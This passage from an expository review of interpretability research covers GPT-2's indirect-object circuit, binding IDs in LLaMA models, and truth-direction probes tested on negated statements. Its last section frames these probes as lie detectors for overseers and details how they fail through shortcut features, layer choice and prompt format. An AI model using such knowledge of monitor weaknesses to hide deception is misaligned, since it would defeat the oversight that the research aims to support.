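The digit-comparing machine from the first section has the same problem. A component that held a − b would produce only two groups, one for each sign, because the answer depends on nothing else. Swap graphs therefore show only the differences that affect the output, and a component may store finer distinctions. The interpretation is safer when the component always affects the output, the variable has few possible values, and the output contains enough information to make coincidences unlikely. The experiments on GPT-2 small therefore used only five names for most graphs and compared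 the probabilities of all possible next words.

The groups can also be tested by using them to control the model. In GPT-2 small and three larger models, giving the likely name movers inputs from prompts with a different indirect object made the original name less likely and the substitute more likely. But in the larger models, the substitute never became nearly as likely as the original had been, even when more than 10% of the heads were changed. The groups therefore capture part of the mechanism in those models, but not enough to replace the answer.

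### Objects that should not matter

Mary is the recipient whether John gives her a drink or a kiss. None of the algorithm's three steps uses the object or the place, so the explanation implies that changing them does not change the answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's.

They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 substitute prompts. In each of the million runs, the connections outside the circuit took their values from the substitute. They measured the disagreement between circuit and model by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 5.15. The maximum, 14.64, occurred on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the model gave the highest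 probability to "Tiffany" and the circuit gave it to "them".

The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a "kiss" or a "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects are involved. The ten worst cases support this only weakly. Four involve a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and the data contained only eight objects.

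A more serious problem is that the substitute prompt usually had a different object and place. The circuit therefore received information about two scenes, which could explain the disagreement. When both prompts had the same object and place, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, and 95% of the runs were below 1.65.

Some large failures remained even then. On a prompt that introduced Stephen and Jacob and ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model predicted Stephen and the circuit predicted Jacob. In all ten of the worst-matched cases the paper lists, the model was right and the circuit repeated the subject's name. Eight of these involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. In three of the ten, however, the substitute prompt happened to contain the subject's name, which may have pushed the circuit toward it.

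These failures are evidence against the circuit because the full model answered correctly. They show that parts of the model outside the circuit sometimes determine which name it predicts, and that an average score of 87% can hide such cases. The model may still use the three steps when the object is a necklace, because the circuit may be missing some of the heads or connections that carry them out.

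*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits for this task also reproduce the model's mistakes, using 60,000 prompts on which the model made 640 errors.

### Repeating the indirect object

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a symmetry that tests the algorithm itself. They mentioned the indirect object again before the final sentence:

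- One extra mention: after the trip to the store, the prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink.
- Two extra mentions: the prompt also adds "Mary sat on a bench".

The answer is still Mary, but both names now occur more than once, so the second step of the algorithm removes both. A model that followed the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between the names. With one extra mention, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

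The average logit differences, each from 200 prompts, were:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra mention of the indirect object | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Repeating the indirect object weakens the model's preference for it, and the effect is not explained by other features of the extra sentence, such as the length it adds to the prompt. Wang and colleagues had already run a control that supports this. When they added a sentence about the indirect object, the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence was about the subject instead, the model did so only 0.4% of the time, and the logit difference was slightly higher than on the original prompts.

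This result is also evidence against a simpler rule. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the task's solution as choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. That rule and the three-step algorithm agree on every prompt in the table of name changes that has a correct answer, so swapping and renaming cannot distinguish them. Extra mentions of Mary can, because the three-step algorithm removes all repeated names and so predicts no preference, while the simpler rule predicts no errors. The model's behavior fell between these predictions. It still preferred the correct name, but less strongly, and the preference weakened further with the second extra mention.

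### Why the circuit did better than the model

The circuit kept a high logit difference on prompts that should have made it fail, but with two extra mentions that difference was more than twice the model's. This mismatch counts against the circuit as an explanation of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation.

In the original circuit, the only route into the duplicate token heads, which detect the repetition, starts at the second mention of the subject. Ablating everything outside the circuit cuts the corresponding routes from all other words. This does little harm on the original prompts, where only the subject recurs, but on the new prompts it removes the evidence that Mary also recurs. The heads then detect only John's repetition, so the name movers avoid John. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the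 subject.

The experimenter has to know which name is the subject before deciding which routes to keep, and that knowledge nearly determines the answer. The circuit's invariance on these prompts is therefore an artifact of how the experimenter runs it.

Attention patterns confirm the diagnosis. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mentions of John and Mary in the full model, but more than twice as strongly to John's in the circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same way. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to John's second mention in both the circuit and the full model, which may be how the model still gets most of these prompts right.

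### What survives

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They restored connections missing from the original circuit and repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. They found all 26 original heads again and did not need to add any others.

| | Original prompts | One extra mention | Two extra mentions |
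|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of connections from the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |

Each extra mention of Mary adds ten connections, which carry information about her repetition to the heads that handle John's. These connections lower the logit difference because they make the S-inhibition heads suppress Mary as well. Adding them brings the circuit closer to the model, but the circuit still recovers only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

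The three-step algorithm is therefore not a full account of how GPT-2 small performs the task. A defender could restrict it to prompts with a single repeated name, where its answers almost always agree with the model's. This restriction is reasonable because Wang and colleagues developed the algorithm on such prompts and reported its weakness with extra mentions. But the restricted algorithm would predict little about the model's behavior on new kinds of sentence.

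Nainani and colleagues describe the circuit as generalizing surprisingly well. The evidence supports this for the set of heads involved, but not for the original circuit's high scores on the new prompts, which the ablation produced. The 92% and 85% overlap in connections is also less impressive than it looks, because the new circuits contain the whole original circuit by construction, and the figures are just 110/120 and 110/130.

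A replacement for the algorithm would have to explain how the heads select between two repeated names. One clue is that, with one extra mention, both the model and its new circuit do better when the indirect object comes first in the prompt, although the order doesn't change the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from previous token head 2.2, which responds mostly to whichever name comes first. They did not test whether changing this head removes the effect, and they leave a detailed account of the selection to future work.

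## Binding entities to attributes: swapping the internal tags

After reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome," a language model should answer "Paris" when asked where Alice lives. To do this, it must associate each entity (here a person) with the right attribute (here a city), which researchers call binding. The task has two obvious symmetries. Reordering the sentences leaves both answers the same, and swapping the two names swaps the answers.

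These facts are made up, so the model can't have stored them in its weights during training and must represent them in its activations. For example, the activation at "Paris" might contain a copy of Alice's name, or the activations at "Alice" and "Paris" might share a tag. Both methods would give answers with the right symmetries, so we can only distinguish them by measuring the model's internals.

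### The binding-ID account

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argue for a common mark. On their account, the model gives each pair an abstract tag, a binding ID, which depends on whether the pair comes first, second or third but not on the particular names or cities. The model adds the tag to the content:

activation at the k-th entity = f(entity) + b(k)

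activation at the k-th attribute = f′(attribute) + b′(k).

To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches hers.

Now suppose that an experimenter rearranges the tags, so that entity j carries tag p(j) and attribute i carries tag q(i). The model should answer a question about entity j with the attribute i for which q(i) = p(j):

i = q⁻¹(p(j)).

Applying one further rearrangement s to all the tags gives (sq)⁻¹(sp(j)) = q⁻¹(p(j)), so s cancels out. Only the match between the two sets of tags matters. For Alice and Bob, the account predicts:

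| Change | Tags that change places | Where does Alice live? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the sentences in the text | names' and cities' | Paris |
| Exchange the names in the text | names' | Rome |
| Move the activations to other positions | none | Paris |
| Exchange the names' tags | names' | Rome |
| Exchange the cities' tags | cities' | Rome |
| Exchange both sets of tags | names' and cities' | Paris |

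The account thus explains the invariance to sentence order by a cancellation, which an experimenter can reproduce inside the model without touching the text.

### Tests with two or three pairs

Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with the language model LLaMA-30b. Their texts named countries instead of cities ("Alice lives in the capital city of France"), so the model also had to recall the capital.

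Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activation at one country with the activation at the corresponding country in a text about other people. The model then assigned the new country to the original person. This counts against the idea that the activation at "France" mainly stores Alice's name, because the transplanted activation came from a text that did not mention her. They call this property factorizability.

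Next they tested position independence. LLaMA models apply position information in every attention layer, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position in the text without altering its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names made almost no difference, though it would have swapped the answers if the model matched names to countries by position. Making a country appear later in the text made it slightly more probable as the answer, whichever person the question was about.

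Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each attribute's median log probability. The correction seems fair, since the drift doesn't depend on who lives where, but it means the accuracies below are computed from corrected outputs.

To exchange tags, they averaged the difference between activations at the second and first pairs over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries averaged out. They added this difference to the first activation and subtracted it from the second. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text:

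| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Attributes' | 0% | 3% | 98%, 100% |
| Entities' | 0% | 1% | 98%, 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97%, 100% |

The scoring considers only the two attributes in the text, so a model that had lost track of which attribute belonged to whom would score about 50%. A score near 0% means the model consistently gave the other person's attribute. The last row is the most informative, because we would expect two interventions that damaged the model to do more harm together, but these two undid each other.

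With only two pairs, the only possible swap is its own inverse, so swapping the entities' tags should have the same effect as swapping the attributes' tags. Three pairs allow a more specific prediction. Moving every entity's tag one place along should give each person the next person's attribute, while moving the attributes' tags the same way should give each person the previous person's. Feng and Steinhardt found the predicted shifts on most of their tasks, more reliably in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families.

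The tags also transferred between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts with three people and countries, then inserted tags measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from texts about people and fruit, and 71% with tags from texts about colored shapes. The task's own tags gave 88%, and guessing would give 33%.

### Exchanges that failed

In the BIOS task, each attribute is a biography about a sentence long, and the question asks for the person's occupation. Replacing the entity's activation worked, but replacing the attribute's did not, because the experimenters replaced only the first token of the biography, while the information about the occupation is spread over many tokens. Since this did not really exchange the attributes, the failure does not count against the account, but it leaves open whether long attributes carry tags at all.

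A multiple-choice task provides a counterexample to the binding-ID account. One text lists the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another swaps the two letters. "Negative" is the same word in the same place in both texts, so on the binding-ID account its activation should be interchangeable between them. But copying the activations at the very end of each option from one text to the other almost completely switched the model's answers. Those activations must contain the letter as well as the word, which is the direct binding that the other tests had counted against. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so the result comes from an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters.

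Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, repeated the cancellation test inside attention heads. Their texts put three objects in three boxes and then give an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. The models seem to leave the stored pairs unchanged and redirect the lookup when the question comes. Patching activations where the answer begins had a stronger effect than patching them just after the swap instruction.

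An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. If the head matches tags, changing the tag in the query should redirect it, and changing the keys to match should restore it. The table shows how often the most-attended pair changed to the one that the tag change targeted:

| Tag changed in | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
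|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 5% | 12% |
| Query | 47% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 34% | 27% |

In Gemma-2-9B the changes largely canceled, although the output logits did not return fully to normal. In the Llama models they did not cancel, and Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the tag mainly in the keys. But changing the query alone had no more effect in these models than a random vector did, so it could not have canceled another change. The experimenters may have missed the direction that encodes the tag in the query. As with BIOS, the symmetry may have failed because the intervention did not perform the exchange.

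### The tag encodes order

Feng and Steinhardt define the tag only by what it does, which leaves open what it encodes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations along which entities mentioned later lie farther. They gave Llama2-7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, asked about the first box, and shifted that box's activation in the question along this direction. In one text the objects were, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. The correct answer was "coffee". When they shifted the activation by one to six steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", respectively.

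The repeated map and the missing coat fit Dai and colleagues' explanation that the model encodes each place in the order as a range of values. A step of fixed size may therefore stay within one range or skip the next.

This is compatible with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt changed an activation's apparent position when the model read it, while Dai and colleagues changed what the activation contained. Dai and colleagues also put filler words before the text, which moves every token later but keeps the boxes in the same order. The value along their direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and almost not at all with the amount of filler. The tag therefore seems to encode a rank in the list, such as "second", rather than a token position.

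The order direction was nearly as clear in texts that mentioned boxes and objects without saying that any object was in any box. The model apparently records order even when there is nothing to bind, and uses matching ranks to find the attribute when a question requires it. The order of names also affected how GPT-2 small handled indirect objects.

A rank is a good tag only if the model can tell neighboring ranks apart. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the two pairs' tags with vectors they chose. The model answered correctly when the vectors were far apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together. If the ranks of a long list have to share a limited range, the model should start to confuse neighbors.

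### Long lists break the positional account

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. They constructed pairs of texts for which three possible retrieval methods predict different answers. Here is a short example:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
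| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The experimenters patch the last token's activation from the second text into a run on the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. At that point the activation contains whatever the model uses to find it. There are four informative outcomes:

- "Jam" means that the activation contained a position, the second group.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name in the question, Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most intuitive one.
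- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means that the replacement had no effect.

A purely positional account implies two symmetries of the transferred activation. Renaming Ann in the second text should make no difference, because she would still be in the second group. If the question in the second text were about a different group, the answer should move to the corresponding group in the original text.

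With 20 groups, the activation behaved this way in Gemma-2-2B only at the two ends of the list. In the middle, the transferred position determined only about 20% of the answers. Most of the others followed the name or the pointer, or came from a group near the transferred position. When the experimenters gave the person in the second text's question a name that did not occur in the original, the name no longer influenced the answer, and the model relied on an imprecise position instead.

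Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the probabilities that the model gave to all 20 candidates. Their formula adds the three mechanisms:

logit of group i = w · N(i; P, σ²) + (lexical weight if i = L) + (reflexive weight if i = R),

where P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms select, and N is a bell curve centered on P whose width σ depends on P. They measured the agreement with the model on a scale from 0 to 1:

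| Prediction | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Exactly the group at the transferred position | 0.44 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Blurred position, name and pointer | 0.95 |

The sharp positional account did worse than guessing with no information, because it assigns all its probability to one group and is often wrong. Comparing it with the full formula is somewhat uneven, since the formula has more than 40 fitted parameters and the sharp account has none. The row for blurred position better shows what the name and the pointer add. It shows that much of the sharp account's failure comes from its precision, but that the other mechanisms are still needed however much the position is blurred.

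How much the model relies on the name or the pointer depends on word order. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "tea" can contain Tim's name, but the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. Matching by name therefore works for "What does Tim love?" but not for "Who loves tea?", where the model has to rely on a pointer. When the answer came first in its group, removing the pointer from the formula reduced the agreement from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the name barely changed it.

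Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the "pointer" is just the finished answer by changing the second text so that its answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod" after the transfer, although it did when they transferred the activation one layer later. The earlier layer's activation must therefore contain something that the model still has to look up.

The same pattern of strong ends and a weak middle appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reproduced it with ten groups in Gemma-2-2B. They exchanged activations in both directions between pairs of texts, and the effect matched the positional account's prediction for only 24% of the pairs. An automatic search for mutually consistent texts mostly selected questions about the first three groups and the last one, leaving out the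 fourth to the ninth.

The model answered more than 98% of these questions correctly, so a test of its answers would have shown almost nothing wrong. In an ordinary run, the position, the name and the pointer all indicate the same group, and the more precise signals make up for the imprecise one. They indicate different groups only in a transfer between mismatched texts.

These results refute the claim that models retrieve bound entities by position alone, at least for the middle of long lists. They cast much less doubt on Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, which used two or three pairs. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, the positional mechanism weakened in the middle as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. The claim that the tag is independent of the names doesn't carry over to long lists, because the lexical mechanism depends on the names.

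The length of the text matters as well as the number of groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the name had less influence, and position became nearly useless in the first half of the text, except for the first group. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### A positional shortcut that shuffling did not expose

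In a large pretrained model, other mechanisms compensate when information about position is blurred. But Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer that relied almost exclusively on position. Each text lists colored shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigns an item to each shape. The model has to name the item assigned to the shape of a given color.

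The model was trained on text with at most eight shapes. It answered perfectly on lists of that length, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists. Activation patching and tests that blocked attention between chosen tokens suggested that this happened because the model found the position of the color in the list, separately found the position of each item's shape, and matched the two positions without ever combining "red" with "circle".

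Buzeta and colleagues shuffled the pairs during training to keep the model from relying on position. Shuffling couldn't prevent the shortcut of matching positions, because it gives the right answer in any order. The shortcut has the task's reordering symmetry, so no reordering test on short lists would detect it. To detect it, a tester has to use positions that didn't occur in training.

They then varied the training:

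| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | position |
| Text with meaningless tokens between the pairs | 57.5% | position, with some matching by content |
| Text and images | 69.5% | matching by content |
| Text and images, then meaningless tokens | 83.6% | matching by content |

In the images, a red circle can appear anywhere, so its location is uninformative. Buzeta and colleagues propose that this forced the model to match colors and shapes by content, and that it kept doing so when the researchers returned to text. Patching results support the claim that the mechanism changed. The cause is less certain, because before the images the model had already trained with meaningless tokens and on naming the shape that goes with a color. Training with meaningless tokens alone left the model relying mainly on position, but the naming task could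 have contributed to the change.

Pretrained models show a similar but smaller difference. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of the strength of matching by content to that of matching by position in three generations of Qwen models. In every generation, the ratio was higher in the version trained on images and text than in the text-only version. It was 2.46 compared with 1.82 in Qwen 3, and the difference was about 0.1 or less in the two earlier generations.

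### Which renamings are admissible

Renaming tests assume that a model should treat one name like another. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a condition for when this is so. Let R be the set of fixed relations between tokens that the task depends on, such as memorized pairs. A permutation π of the vocabulary is admissible if it preserves R:

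w is in R exactly when π(w) is in R.

If the task depends only on the text, R is empty and every renaming is admissible. Feng and Steinhardt's main task also requires the model to know that Paris is the capital of France, so swapping "France" and "Thailand" throughout the vocabulary is admissible only if "Paris" and "Bangkok" are swapped too. With three countries and their capitals, only 6 of the 720 permutations of the six words preserve the relation.

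Musat and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, an admissible permutation of the input leaves every attention score unchanged and permutes the output in the same way. If the training data also have this symmetry, weights that start symmetric stay symmetric throughout training. The proof assumes that the token embeddings are at right angles to one another and that part of each attention head is fixed. It doesn't show that a network starting with ordinary random weights will become symmetric, although the networks in their experiments moved in that direction.

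The theory also describes how memorized pairs can delay the learning of a general lookup. A network can often predict "Turing" after "Alan" without reading the rest of the text, and it learns this kind of association first. From then on, the lookup mechanism learns only from cases where the association is missing or wrong. In the limit of a large vocabulary, this multiplies its training signal by

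r + (1 − r)v,

where r is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorized partner, and v is the share of common tokens whose partner in the text is not the usual one. If both are 10%, the signal falls to 19% of what it would otherwise be. A network that has learned mainly the association will fail when a text pairs Alan with Baker, even though a rule that simply looked up the pair in the text would treat both surnames alike.

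## Truth directions: negating the statement

Language models memorize many facts, such as which country Paris is in. Several groups of researchers have proposed that a model's activations also encode whether a statement is true, and that a single direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones on any topic. An overseer who knew this truth direction could detect lies by comparing what a model writes with what its activations encode.

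To look for such a direction, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, record the model's activation v(x) near the end of each statement x, and train a probe. A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(w · v(x) + b),

where w is the direction, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is meant as the probability that x is true.

Negation, which swaps true and false, tests this interpretation. A probe that tracks truth should satisfy

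p(not x) = 1 − p(x).

### Probes that failed on negated statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. Their probes did well on topics left out of training, but almost none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the work with the language model LLaMA-30b and then negated statements from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the range of accuracies over three layers:

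| Test statements | No negated set in training | One negated set in training |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 81–83% | – |
| Science, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included both the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic, but accuracy was still poor.

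Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some property that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One of their candidates is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%, but the probes scored as low as 37% on negated science statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right and so score about 18%, and the actual results lie between these two figures.

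### Truth, and truth tied to polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a repair with two directions. They collected affirmative statements on six topics, negated them all, and recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the final period, in layer 12. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activations is

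v(x) ≈ μ + t · G + t · n · P,

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). G is the general truth direction, and P is a truth direction tied to polarity.

Negating a statement reverses both t and n. The term with G therefore changes sign, as a representation of truth should, while the term with P stays the same:

| Statement | t | n | t · n |
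|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column records whether the city and the country match. A network could determine this without processing the word "not". An affirmative statement is true exactly when they match, so the match is a perfect shortcut feature in training data without negations.

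The formula also shows when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. True and false affirmative statements differ along G + P, so training finds roughly that direction. True and false negated statements differ along G − P. The probe therefore separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If G is longer than P, the probe works on negated statements too. If they are equally long, it can't separate them, and if P is longer, it ranks them the wrong way round. (This ignores random variation in the activations, which also affects the direction that training finds.)

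In layer 12, the direction learned from affirmative statements did not accurately separate true negated statements from false ones, while G separated true from false for both kinds. On a topic left out of training, P alone was highly accurate on affirmative statements but had nearly zero accuracy on negated ones. True and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along G. That fits the idea that P reflects whether the terms in a statement match, since 51 and 62 don't belong together the way Paris and France do.

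Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on G and compared it with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. On new topics the two were about equally accurate, at 94%, so including negated statements in the training data was enough to fix the original failure. Because both methods were trained on negated statements, success on them is no longer surprising, and tests on other material are more informative. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the detector scored 75% and the ordinary probe 70%. On 104 clearly truthful or clearly false replies that the model gave in role-playing scenarios, the detector scored 95% and the probe 79%.

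Later work found limits to this approach. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on bare statements, both affirmative and negated, can perform poorly in chat settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other properties that lie-detecting probes have picked up, including a text's style and probability.

### Why a score near zero is informative

Accuracy depends on the score threshold a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. Most later studies therefore use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5.

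Suppose a probe gives these scores, before σ is applied:

| Statement | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Japan | true | −2 |
| Rome is not in Spain | true | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 2 |
| Rome is not in Italy | false | 3 |

Both true statements score below both false ones, so the AUROC is 0. If the probe classifies statements with positive scores as true, its accuracy is also 0%. If the word "not" lowers every score by a further 5, the probe classifies all four statements as false and its accuracy rises to 50%, although the AUROC is still 0. A shift like this could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann measured no accuracies below 37%.

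An AUROC of 0.5 has many possible causes. The probe may be picking up noise, a feature that registers only the presence of "not", or G and P in equal measure. An AUROC near 0 on a large test set rules these out, because the probe separates true from false almost perfectly with the sign reversed. Its score must depend on something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A feature that negation leaves unchanged, such as a match between city and country, behaves this way.

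### Stronger models and later layers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that probes failed on negated statements because of the language models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes passed on none of the topics in the two versions of Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 even on affirmative statements, so the probes were not creating the truth direction.

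This is reasonable evidence that better models represent truth more consistently, but the criterion was lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 passed. It also treated scores of 0.49 and 0.01 as equal failures. Bao and colleagues examined only one layer of each model.

How well a truth probe generalizes to negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

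Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each of the two directions explained:

| Layer | General truth direction G | Direction tied to polarity P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, G explained more than P, whose share was shrinking. This agrees with the calculation above, since P dominates where the probes rank negated statements backward and G dominates where they rank them correctly. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, lies at the crossover. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction picture as a snapshot of a transition, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Layers 12 and 13, which Bao and colleagues chose for the 8B models, are close to the same crossover, so choosing a different layer might have changed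 their count of topics.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly "sentence polarity". That can't be quite right, because all the affirmative statements have the same polarity, so polarity alone could not separate the true ones from the false ones. A feature that registers whether the city and the country match fits both the near-perfect score on affirmative statements and the near-zero score on negated ones. On this reading, the model first computes whether they match and later combines the result with the word "not". The information does appear in this order in the probe results, but that doesn't establish that the later layers compute truth from the earlier feature. Poulis and colleagues also did not study the model's outputs.

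They also tried changes to the prompt that don't affect whether the statement is true. With "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, probes for simple facts had almost entirely different directions from probes trained on the bare statement. When the control kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions hardly changed, so the question alone did not cause the difference. A model could still represent truth reliably in each setting, but a single fixed direction would not capture it in both.

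### Training a probe to obey the negation rule

All these probes need labeled statements, which are unavailable when people don't know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the negation rule as a training goal instead of a test. The argument for it was that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy.

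CCS uses pairs of texts that can't both be right, such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". It trains a linear probe to minimize

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

averaged over all pairs. The first term enforces the negation rule. A probe could satisfy that term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 obey the rule but have a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Before training, the experimenter normalizes the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

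In the original experiments, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the final answer depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair. CCS answers "yes" when

½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] > ½.

Exchanging x⁺ and x⁻ changes the left side to 1 minus its old value, which reverses the answer for any direction w. The final answers therefore satisfy the negation rule by construction, even for a probe with a random direction, just as averaged attribution maps satisfy the symmetries of an image.

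In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random directions had an average accuracy of 64%, CCS had 71%, and a probe trained on labels had 87%. The direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most, which ignores the consistency rule, had 73%. CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the pairs themselves. Random directions scored above 50% partly because the experimenters used the labels to choose which end of a direction meant "true", taking whichever was more accurate. The loss doesn't determine this, because a reversed probe obeys the rule equally well, like the machine that gets every comparison of two digits the wrong way round.

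Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain sentences paired with their negations. Their probes achieved low losses but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes' average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. The probes had learned to detect "not", a feature that reverses under negation as the rule requires. They were small neural networks, which can detect differences that remain after normalization more easily than linear probes can.

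### Arbitrary features and planted distractors

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the problem is general. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way at all, for example by whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

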